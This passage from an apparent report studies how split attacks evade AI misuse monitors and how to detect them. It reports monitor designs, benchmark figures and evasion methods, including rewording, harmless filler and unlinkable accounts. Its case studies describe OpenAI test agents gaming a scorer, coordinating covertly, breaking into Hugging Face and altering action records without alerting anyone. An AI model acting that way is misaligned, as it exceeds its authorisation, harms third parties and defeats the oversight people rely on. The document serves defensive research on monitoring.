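- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

This is the *detection boundary*, which *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits to Ingster and, independently, to Jin. Below the boundary, even a test given the exact number and strength of the signals does no better than guessing. Above it, higher criticism succeeds without that information. Cai and Wu showed in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) that higher criticism remains optimal for many kinds of scores that don't follow a bell curve. This matters because monitors' scores rarely follow one.

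With a million accounts, the boundary is at a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations if 100 accounts are involved and about 3.1 if ten are. These figures are rough guides because the theory describes the limit as N grows to infinity. In theory, checking only the highest score should also detect a thousand accounts shifted by two standard deviations, but as calculated above, it would usually fail when there are a million accounts in total.

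Higher criticism can detect an attack without identifying the accounts involved. In the example, about 300 accounts score above 3.5, and 67 of them are part of the attack. An auditor who examined 20 of the 300 at random would almost certainly pick at least one of the 67. But in a split attack, the auditor might find nothing wrong with that account, because it did only a harmless-looking part of the work.

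The test is also sensitive to errors in the provider's estimate of how harmless accounts score. If they score above 3.5 just 29% more often than the provider believes, they produce the same excess with no attack at all. Donoho and Jin found that scores from gene activity data similarly didn't follow the distribution that theory predicted, so they rescaled the scores before applying the test. A provider would have to recheck its estimate whenever it released a new model or attracted a new kind of customer. Higher criticism also wouldn't help in the earlier example of 100 weak pieces among 900 harmless ones. The plain sum is the better test there because the signals are too common and too weak.

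### How nuclear inspectors divide the problem

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check that a country isn't taking plutonium or uranium from its civilian plants to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In an *abrupt diversion*, someone removes a significant quantity (8 kilograms for plutonium) in a single action. In a *protracted diversion*, someone removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. Inspectors can find signs of an abrupt diversion by verifying the inventory partway through the period, and signs of a protracted one by evaluating the material balance for the whole period.

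To calculate the balance, inspectors take the amount of material at the start of the period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is there at the end. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*. It is almost never zero, even when nobody has diverted any material, because every measurement has some error. These errors can therefore mask a small loss, just as the ordinary variation in a monitor's scores can mask a split attack.

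Suppose a plant draws up a balance every month, and each balance has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. Someone takes 8 kilograms over a year. The inspectors can test each month separately or test the year's total, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per year either way.

| Test | 8 kg in one month | 8 kg spread evenly over twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Each month separately | almost certain detection that month | 26% chance of detection during the year |
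| Total for the year | 75% chance, at the end of the year | 75% chance, at the end of the year |

Monthly tests would quickly expose a large theft but would probably miss a slow one. The annual test is equally likely to catch either, but by the time it catches the large theft, the thief may have had the material for up to a year.

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, explain why inspectors can't have the most sensitive and the most timely detection at once. They assume a thief who knows the test and spreads the loss in the way that is hardest to detect. Against such a thief, testing the total gives the highest chance of detection that inspectors can guarantee. Intermediate counts don't raise that guaranteed chance, but without them inspectors learn nothing until the end. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* reaches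 the same conclusion.

In real balances, errors in measuring the monthly stock also help the annual test. The stock at the end of March is the same as the stock at the start of April, so if inspectors overestimate it, too little material appears to be missing in March and too much in April. The two errors cancel in the total for the year, but they make the monthly figures less reliable.

Page's test is a compromise, since it adds up small losses but can raise an alarm at any time. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared it with other tests on how quickly each detected a loss and how likely each was to detect an abrupt one. Avenhaus and colleagues tried several procedures on a model of a large reprocessing plant with different patterns of loss, and none was best in every case. They also warn against running all the procedures at once, because there would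 be too many false alarms. Three independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each would have a combined rate of about 14%.

A provider can run two tests and get about as many false alarms as one test would give if it raises both thresholds. In the earlier example of an AI account, Page's test and the single-score test each raised one false alarm per 10,000 harmless tasks. If the provider raises the thresholds until each test gives one per 20,000, the combined rate stays at about one per 10,000. Page's test then takes about 130 tasks to detect the small shift instead of 115, and the single-score test catches the single blatant act 54% of the time instead of 61%. Running both tests is worth these small losses because either test alone is close to useless against one of the two kinds of attack.

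A nuclear inspector knows which material to include in the balance because the plant has a fence around it, but an AI provider has to decide which transcripts' scores to add together. A company that monitors its own agents can add up scores by project or by the system the agents are working on, and a provider can do the same for a customer with one account. But if the 100 pieces of an attack come from 100 different accounts, each account's total includes only one piece, and the provider is back to catching 2% of the pieces. To do better, it needs a monitor that can work out from the transcripts which ones belong together.

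## Monitors that compare many contexts: designs and test results

If an attacker sends all the pieces of a task in one conversation, the defender knows that they belong together. The monitor only has to judge them as a whole, and this works fairly well in tests. Detecting the attack is harder when the pieces are in separate conversations under one account, and harder still when each piece comes from a different account.

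### Following one conversation

A *sequential monitor* checks the whole conversation so far each time a new request arrives. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, tested this approach on DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks that include agent tasks, image generation and question answering. Each task has a version divided into harmless-looking steps. Attacks using these divided versions succeeded against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 87% of the time on average.

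A small language model with carefully written instructions, used as a sequential monitor, had a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed the reasoning model o3-mini and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many unrelated tasks. The paper calls this kind of defence "surprisingly easy".

Each check should use little compute because a sequential monitor reprocesses all the earlier requests whenever a new one arrives. In a conversation with seven requests of equal length, it processes 28 requests' worth of text instead of seven. With 100 requests, it processes 5,050 requests' worth, unless it can reuse earlier computation.

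*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested sequential monitors more strictly, using 582 harmful and 583 harmless transcripts made from DecomposedHarm's agent tasks with simulated tools. With false positives limited to 10%, a sequential monitor caught 96% of the harmful transcripts. A monitor that received only the agent's current message still caught 78%. Most of these attacks could therefore be detected from a single step, which makes them easier to catch than attacks whose pieces all look like ordinary traffic.

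The researchers also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. They defined a *harm window*, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that completes the attack. The sequential monitor's first flag fell inside this window in only 17% of attacks, and nearly all the others came before the window opened. An early flag can still stop an attack, but a reviewer who opens the transcript at that point may find only preparatory steps and dismiss it. The figure is low partly because the monitor often flagged the user's request, which falls just outside the window because it comes right before the agent's first harmful message. A version that judged only the agent's actions reached 43%.

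That version also detected attacks in which the harmful instruction comes from outside the conversation, such as in an email that the agent opens. The original sequential monitor had an AUROC of 0.52 on these attacks, hardly better than guessing, while the version that judged actions had 0.985. The two were almost equal on the split tasks. But with most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent had refused to do anything harmful.

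### Following one account

A person can easily start a new conversation for each piece. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a benchmark for monitors that follow an account from one conversation to the next. They wanted questions for which an attacker would really need a strong model, so they started with 4,800 candidates and kept those that

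- several strong models answered in the same way,
- models with safety training refused, and
- weak models usually got wrong.

This left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. GPT-5 gave the right answer to only 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, mostly because it refused. A weak model got 51% right by dividing the questions into innocent-looking parts and combining GPT-5's answers. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

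Checking each prompt separately worked poorly. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.60 on the pieces. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. The test was demanding because the harmless prompts also came from questions about dangerous subjects, though ones that models generally answer.

The researchers then tried two ways of giving a monitor an account's history. The simpler one passes on the most recent prompts. It worked when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but not when the attacker sent so many harmless prompts that the harmful ones were no longer among the most recent. The better method keeps a buffer of up to 30 prompts with the highest suspicion scores, however old they are, and has a language model judge them together.

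If an account sent 400 prompts and 20 were harmful, its last 30 prompts would include 1.5 harmful ones on average. If the scores follow bell curves and separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.76, the 30 most suspicious prompts would include about six harmful ones. The other 24 would be harmless prompts with high scores, so the second judge's task would still be difficult.

With the buffer, the AUROC of Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Much of the benefit therefore depends on a model that can reason about the prompts together. Enough harmless filler still raised every tested monitor's false-positive rate considerably. The method also assumes that the attacker keeps using the same account.

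### Why more text can make a monitor worse

Current models can process very long texts, so a provider could give a monitor everything. Azarafrooz compared this with a selective approach in a benchmark of 54 scenarios, each spread over a few dozen sessions. In 26 scenarios, someone carries out an attack across sessions. Another 14 contain ordinary work, and the other 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals.

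All three monitors in the comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session separately, another received the full log of user messages, and the third received only the 50 messages that a ranking program found most unusual. For a harder version of the benchmark, Azarafrooz had another model reword most of the sessions that the single-session monitor had flagged, so that they no longer raised an alarm.

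| What the monitor received | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 28 harmless scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 most unusual messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

After the rewording, the monitor with the full log caught five of the 12 attacks in which no single session raised an alarm. But it missed six other attacks in which at least one session would have raised an alarm by itself. The monitor probably gave the few suspicious sessions less weight because they were among many that looked like authorised work. Lack of space was not the cause, since the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window.

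The selective monitor did best on the reworded attacks, but with only 26 of them the ranking is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its recall, about 54% to 86%, overlaps the single-session monitor's, 35% to 71%. The comparison also favoured the selective monitor because the rewording was aimed at the single-session one. An attacker who adapted to the ranking program might get past the selective monitor too. Azarafrooz, who works at the company Intrinsec AI, tested only Claude models and describes the results as a first indication.

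This benchmark gives the monitor each scenario's sessions already grouped together. A provider with millions of conversations would first have to find the few dozen that belong to one attack.

### Clustering transcripts from many accounts

Brown and colleagues designed their 2026 monitor to compare contexts while requests are still coming in. It uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings, so a program can compare two texts by multiplying the matching numbers in their embeddings and adding up the results. The pieces of an attacker's task often have something in common because they serve the same goal, even when the attacker disguises them.

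For each new request, the system takes these steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request and its context a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the context into a list of numbers.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier contexts. If the nearest cluster is similar enough, the context joins it and the centre shifts slightly. Otherwise the context starts a new cluster.
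4. The cluster stores the context with its score, removes duplicates and ranks its entries from most to least suspicious.
5. If the request itself has a fairly high score, or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicious entries, a second judge examines the request together with the most suspicious earlier entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has enough evidence when its highest scores add up to a set total and several of its entries reach a minimum score. For example, suppose the standard monitor refuses requests only above 0.9, and a cluster needs three entries of at least 0.4 with a total of at least 1.5. Three accounts each send a request, and the scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so the standard monitor would allow all three. If these requests end up in the same cluster, the next request to join it goes to the second judge.

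Only the highest scores count, so many harmless, low-scoring entries can't push a cluster over the threshold, as they could if the system added up every score. The second judge was GPT-4.1-mini, the same small model that did the first scoring. Any improvement over the standard monitor therefore came from giving the model more evidence, and a stronger second judge might do better.

### What a request costs

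A monitor that works during a conversation must not delay every user. Brown and colleagues give the cost of one request as

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC

An O(…) term describes how the amount of computation grows. The first is for the standard monitor, whose computation doesn't depend on how much traffic came before. In the second, d is the length of an embedding and M is the number of clusters, so dM is the work of comparing the request with every cluster centre, and M log M is the work of sorting the results. C is the computation used by the second judge, and q is 1 if the request goes to that judge and 0 if it doesn't.

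The monitor saves computation by comparing each request with clusters instead of every earlier transcript. With a million transcripts, 10,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, comparing a request with every transcript would take a billion multiplications. Comparing it with every cluster takes ten million, which a modern processor can do in milliseconds. Clustering all the transcripts again for each request would take on the order of a million billion multiplications.

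For about 99% of requests, the delay was almost the same as with the standard monitor alone, because q was 0 and the comparisons were quick. The rest had to wait for a second judge, another language model, to examine several transcripts. If the second judge takes two seconds and handles one request in 100, it adds an average of 0.02 seconds per request, but the user who made that one request waits the full two seconds. These delays probably fall mostly on people such as security engineers, whose honest work looks suspicious, so a provider with many such customers would delay a larger share of requests.

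The standard monitor probably uses the most compute, even though it appears in the formula only as O(1), because it runs a language model on every request. A classifier by Alfano and colleagues, which works on the model's internal activations, might replace it. Running the classifier on one additional graphics processor lowered the model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. A better first score could also improve the clusters' rankings, though clustering would probably add less to a stronger standard monitor.

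### How much the clustering monitor caught

Brown and colleagues tested the system on 50 split attacks, in which a planning program gave pieces of cybersecurity exercises to separate AI agents. They mixed the attacks with harmless conversations from collections of coding and web tasks, and repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

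| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 66% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85% | 4.3% |

The last two rows may matter most to a provider. To catch 85% of attacks, the standard monitor had to refuse twice as many harmless conversations as the clustering monitor. Even the standard monitor's recall was much higher here than the 20% that the same researchers had measured earlier for attacks split across accounts, probably in part because a single refusal anywhere in an attack now counted as catching it.

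The clustering monitor also caught attacks earlier. With a hundred times as much harmless traffic, the researchers' measure of time to detection was 25 harmful steps for the clustering monitor and 37 for the standard monitor. This measure counts a missed attack at its full length, so part of the gain came from missing fewer attacks. The clustering monitor caught 85% of attacks in this comparison and the standard monitor caught 68%, though their false-positive rates may also have differed. Twenty-five steps is still a long time, but the researchers report that the clustering monitor generally flagged attacks before their most harmful stages.

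These false-positive rates would be a serious problem for a large provider. At 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. A provider could send flagged conversations for review instead of refusing them, but that is far more than people could check. The test deliberately used a strict policy that forbade exercises security students do every day, and a narrower policy might produce fewer false alarms.

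Brown and colleagues also found that the advantage of clustering narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly because the false-positive rates differ between the two traffic levels. But to catch about 85% of attacks, the clustering monitor had to refuse about 3% of harmless conversations at the lower level and 4.3% at the higher one.

Larger clusters may cause problems because they collect more harmless contexts with high scores. Suppose 1% of harmless contexts score above 0.4. A cluster with 100 harmless contexts would have about one such entry, but a cluster with 10,000 would have about 100. The larger cluster would meet the threshold of three entries even without an attack. If there were an attack, the harmless entries could displace its pieces from what the second judge receives. A provider could raise the thresholds or use smaller clusters, but would then be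 more likely to miss an attack or separate its pieces. The largest test had only about 27,200 harmless conversations, so it doesn't show how the monitor would perform with millions.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

An attacker who knows about the monitor will try to avoid it, so Brown and colleagues had six people attack successive versions of it for two months. The six attackers made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and the cluster each request had joined, which a real attacker normally couldn't.

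They found two main weaknesses. Related pieces could end up in different clusters, so no single cluster gathered enough evidence to be reviewed promptly. Ambiguous but harmless entries could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, the researchers had the system draw on several nearby clusters for each request, remove duplicate entries and pass on only the most suspicious ones.

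The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which someone tried to mislead the second judge with false information, and all 29 in which someone split a task within one conversation. These rates are hard to generalise because the six people attacked a system that kept changing.

The monitor also caught ordinary *jailbreaks*, attempts to talk a model into doing something it should refuse, although the researchers hadn't designed it to. People attempting jailbreaks often try many variations, which fall into the same cluster even when each comes from a different account. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material accumulated in other sessions, while additional text within the same conversation helped only up to a point. Comparing contexts may therefore help most against attackers who need many attempts.

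Brown and colleagues don't consider the problem solved. A determined attacker can still disguise the pieces well enough to complete part of a task.

### When harmless users ask for the same things

Clustering can show that several requests concern the same subject, but not that one person will combine the answers. To address this, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained an embedding model to place pieces of the same harmful plan close together, even when they concern different subjects. A second embedding model, without this training, helps avoid linking harmless users who ask about related things. The system uses no account information. On a dataset of 3.62 million requests, it detected more than 76% of harmful plans with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

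*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, was much less encouraging. The researchers collected 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. They assumed that an attacker could use accounts that the provider could not connect. They allowed a defence to wrongly refuse at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

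Under these limits, TwinGate and a clustering monitor modelled on the one by Brown and colleagues stopped no attacks. The best other practical defence within the limits let 98% succeed. The clustering monitor could distinguish requests for the relevant pieces from ordinary traffic well, with an AUROC of 0.97. But its AUROC for telling an attacker's requests from harmless users' requests for the same pieces was 0.50, the same as guessing.

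Suppose an attack needs three pieces, and harmless users make 10, 20 and 30 requests for them. The defender can't tell which request for a piece comes from the attacker, so a sure way to stop the attack is to refuse everyone the piece with the fewest harmless requests. This costs 10 wrongful refusals. A defender who does this only half the time wrongly refuses five requests on average and stops half the attacks. In general, if d is the number of harmless requests for the least popular piece and B is the average number of wrongful refusals the defender can accept, the attack succeeds with a probability of at least

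1 − B/d

With one acceptable refusal and ten harmless requests, that is 90%. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that even a monitor with unlimited computing power and perfect understanding of every request can't do better if nothing else sets the attacker's requests apart.

If harmless users ask for a piece repeatedly from established accounts and the attacker uses new ones, the defender can refuse the piece to new accounts only. In one such case, an ideal monitor could stop every attack while refusing only 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. However, retries weaken this defence. With refusals limited to 1%, attacks on the same monitor would succeed 37% of the time if the attacker could try each piece twice, and 92% of the time with sixteen tries. Recall may also be lower in practice than in the earlier test, which counted a single refusal as a catch even if the attacker could have tried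 again from another account.

The researchers built their harmless requests to match the attacks, and they don't claim that real traffic looks like this. Brown and colleagues used general coding and web conversations, which probably contained few requests for exactly the same pieces. Their 66% and the later study's zero therefore come from very different conditions. A provider would probably do better against attacks with unusual pieces than against those made up of common requests. To catch more of the second kind, it would need other evidence, such as a shared payment method, or a way to make new accounts expensive.

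### From misuse to sabotage by AI instances

All the clustering tests simulated misuse by people, so nobody knows how well the method would work against AI instances that sabotage their own tasks. Such instances might be harder to group, because each would have a different task and the embeddings would mostly reflect that task.

Some evidence suggests that combining records helps. Kitaoka, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested split attacks by teams of AI agents in *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks*. A monitor that received a whole team's transcripts flagged 41% of the attacks, compared with 3.4% when it judged each agent separately. But the researchers told the monitor which agents formed the team, and a clustering monitor would have to discover that itself.

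Pramod and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. A monitor that kept track of suspicious developments caught the side task, but monitors that were only given more of the history missed it. This result fits Azarafrooz's finding that selecting the right evidence can matter more than having all of it.

*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that can help defenders find misbehaviour without knowing in advance what it looks like. The tool divides agents' transcripts into individual actions, summarises each one and turns the summaries into embeddings. It then highlights actions that are much more common in one group of runs than in others, for a person to examine. A company could use it to compare a new model with its predecessor on the same tasks. However, the tool would not highlight a harmful action that every group performs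 equally often.

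## Two real cases from 2025 and 2026

Nearly all the measurements so far come from attacks that researchers staged. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a detailed account of a real attack. In 2025, a group of people divided an espionage campaign into small jobs for Claude. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, although nobody had told them to.

### Espionage in small tasks

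In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

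The operators used a program that divided each intrusion into technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, kept track of the attack and collected the results. According to Anthropic, each task appeared legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

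The 80% to 90% figure calls for some caution because Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured a share of the work. Outside security researchers also criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical indicators, such as network addresses, that would let other companies look for the same attackers. Anthropic's main evidence is the pace of the campaign, which peaked at several operations per second. No person could work that fast, but an ordinary script could, so the pace is better evidence of automation than of how much Claude decided for itself.

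Claude also reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually led to the campaign's detection. It doesn't say which monitor detected it or how many sessions had gone by, so the case doesn't test any particular cross-context monitor. Still, recognizing an attack as sustained requires looking at more than one request.

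Some of the signs Anthropic mentions would be much clearer across many requests than in any single one. One is the request rate. At three requests a second, an account would send 10,800 an hour, which a provider could notice without reading any of them. Another is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, because it was analysing stolen files. The range of targets might also have been a clue. A security tester with permission to examine one bank would not be unusual, but a customer examining a bank, a chemical manufacturer and several governments would deserve a closer look.

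None of these signs would be conclusive, since a large security firm could have such a list of clients. The operators could also have hidden the request rate by using more accounts. With 100 accounts, 10,800 requests an hour would be 108 per account, which might pass for normal use of a coding agent.

After the first alarm, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have stayed open for days after the alarm. Split attacks generally pose this problem, because a defender who finds the first piece still doesn't know where all the others are. We also don't know how long the campaign had been running before the alarm, so we can't calculate the full response delay.

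Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing better ways to investigate large operations spread over many sessions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second case began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. To prove success, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on this test. It meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but they could all install software from the same internal package store. The agents discovered they could use the store to leave each other messages.

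Most of the figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

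Three hours after the first message appeared on the message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. When the attack started, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in.

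About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but without its usual safeguards against cyber misuse.

### All for a test score

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try things outside the rules.

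Within hours, the agents had worked out the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from data on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test didn't actually include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags, without the attack.

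In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) gave a slightly different motive, stealing the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the model had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these classifications closely and note that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. In either case, the agents wanted to pass a test, and the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product.

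AI instances need a shared aim to act together. Here, being stuck on similar tasks was enough to give a few hundred copies that aim, so it doesn't have to come from a consistent long-term goal. This makes such coordination more likely than if it required one.

### How the agents divided the work

One agent did much of the organising. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget for reasoning. It also took over the first agent's notes. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced to it.

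Other agents specialised in looking for login details, maintaining shared tools or recruiting volunteers for risky experiments. The recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, because an experiment could ruin a volunteer's chance of passing its own task. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then concluded "Sacrifice rational" in its reasoning.

The agents also had rules for avoiding conflicts, which let an agent veto a plan or ask the others to hold off. These rules worked some of the time. In one case, an agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. In other cases, agents overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

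It's unclear whether removing the organisers would have ended the attack. Only 25 of the 100 sampled agents gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason for joining. Early on 12 July, all 11 main coordinators stopped running, and activity then fell sharply. But a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. The attack had also revealed little about the scorer by then.

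OpenAI thinks the cooperation came partly from training. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and some agents carried this habit over to tasks where the tool wasn't available. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on.

Wijk and colleagues also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. They suggest that copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, may share enough context to fill in the rest. The human investigators lacked that shared context and found the messages hard to interpret. A monitor that reads only the messages might have the same trouble.

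### The agents that declined

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

A few agents did refuse. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Others set narrower limits. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed it had also found the Hugging Face login details, so its objection to deceiving a person didn't extend to breaking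 into servers.

No agent warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some of those agents decided reporting wasn't part of their task, and others had no obvious way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. Giving agents a channel for reporting other agents would probably be cheap, but a company shouldn't count on many reports, since so few agents considered reporting.

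### Four warnings

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble four times, starting more than six weeks before the break-in. The table follows the company's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
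| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic had brought down the package store, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the known security holes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
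| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of the package store's credentials | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand given that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about agents probing a network would not have seemed very strange. But the responders also knew that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, which was not part of the test. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although at least two groups of staff had come across it by then.

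On 5 July, OpenAI treated the problem as a security fault in one piece of software. Rebuilding the package store wiped the old board but didn't change the agents, some of which ran on a model that had been in training while an earlier board existed. The agents had a new board about a day after the tests resumed.

Hugging Face had the least information about the agents but was the first company to stop them. It detected the intrusion itself, cut off access on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to the agents on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins because of the attack, and its own investigation had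 found the name of OpenAI's package store.

OpenAI now says that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It is still reviewing why they didn't, and has since written stricter rules for escalation. The warnings were scattered across staff, much as a split attack is scattered across transcripts, but here each warning was suspicious on its own.

### Monitors that weren't running

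OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The timing makes this plausible. The first message on the rebuilt store dates from the afternoon of 8 July, and Hugging Face's servers first leaked internal data about 60 hours later. The claim would still be true even if the monitors had taken 36 hours to raise the alarm.

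A small random sample would probably have been enough too. If OpenAI had examined 1% of the transcripts while the agents were running, with 80% recall, it would have had about a 99.99% chance of catching at least one of the 1,200 agents on the board. Even a 0.2% sample would have given it an 85% chance. Catching one in the first three hours, when there were only 53 agents, would have required a larger sample. The chance would have been 35% with a 1% sample and 99% with a 10% sample.

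These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that the monitor's misses are independent, although most of the agents were copies of one model and reasoned in similar ways. Many of the transcripts were also millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so examining even 1% of tens of thousands of them would have taken a lot of computing power. Still, with so many agents, the defender had a lot of room for error.

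There are better reasons to be careful with OpenAI's claim. The company tested its monitors only after using what it had learned from the incident to improve their recall for this kind of behaviour. It doesn't say how many false alarms they would have raised in a test where every agent is supposed to be hacking something. Paging the security team also doesn't stop an attack. On 27 June, staff received an alert, identified the test behind it and let the test continue.

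OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, a separate model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect, on a set of transcripts from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript. Because it can block an action without waiting for a person, it might have prevented some of the harm.

### Did the agents hide?

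The agents made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about avoiding human attention. The clearest deception was aimed at Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions. A search for agents that had manipulated their written reasoning to fool the scorer found none, but some agents altered small parts of the record of their actions, apparently as experiments in fooling the scorer.

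The investigators can't rule out a few more serious cases, because an agent that hid well might not have shown up in their search. But most of the agents discussed their plans openly in text that OpenAI was storing, so a monitor would probably have much higher recall on these transcripts than against agents that wanted to hide from people.

### What the investigators could examine

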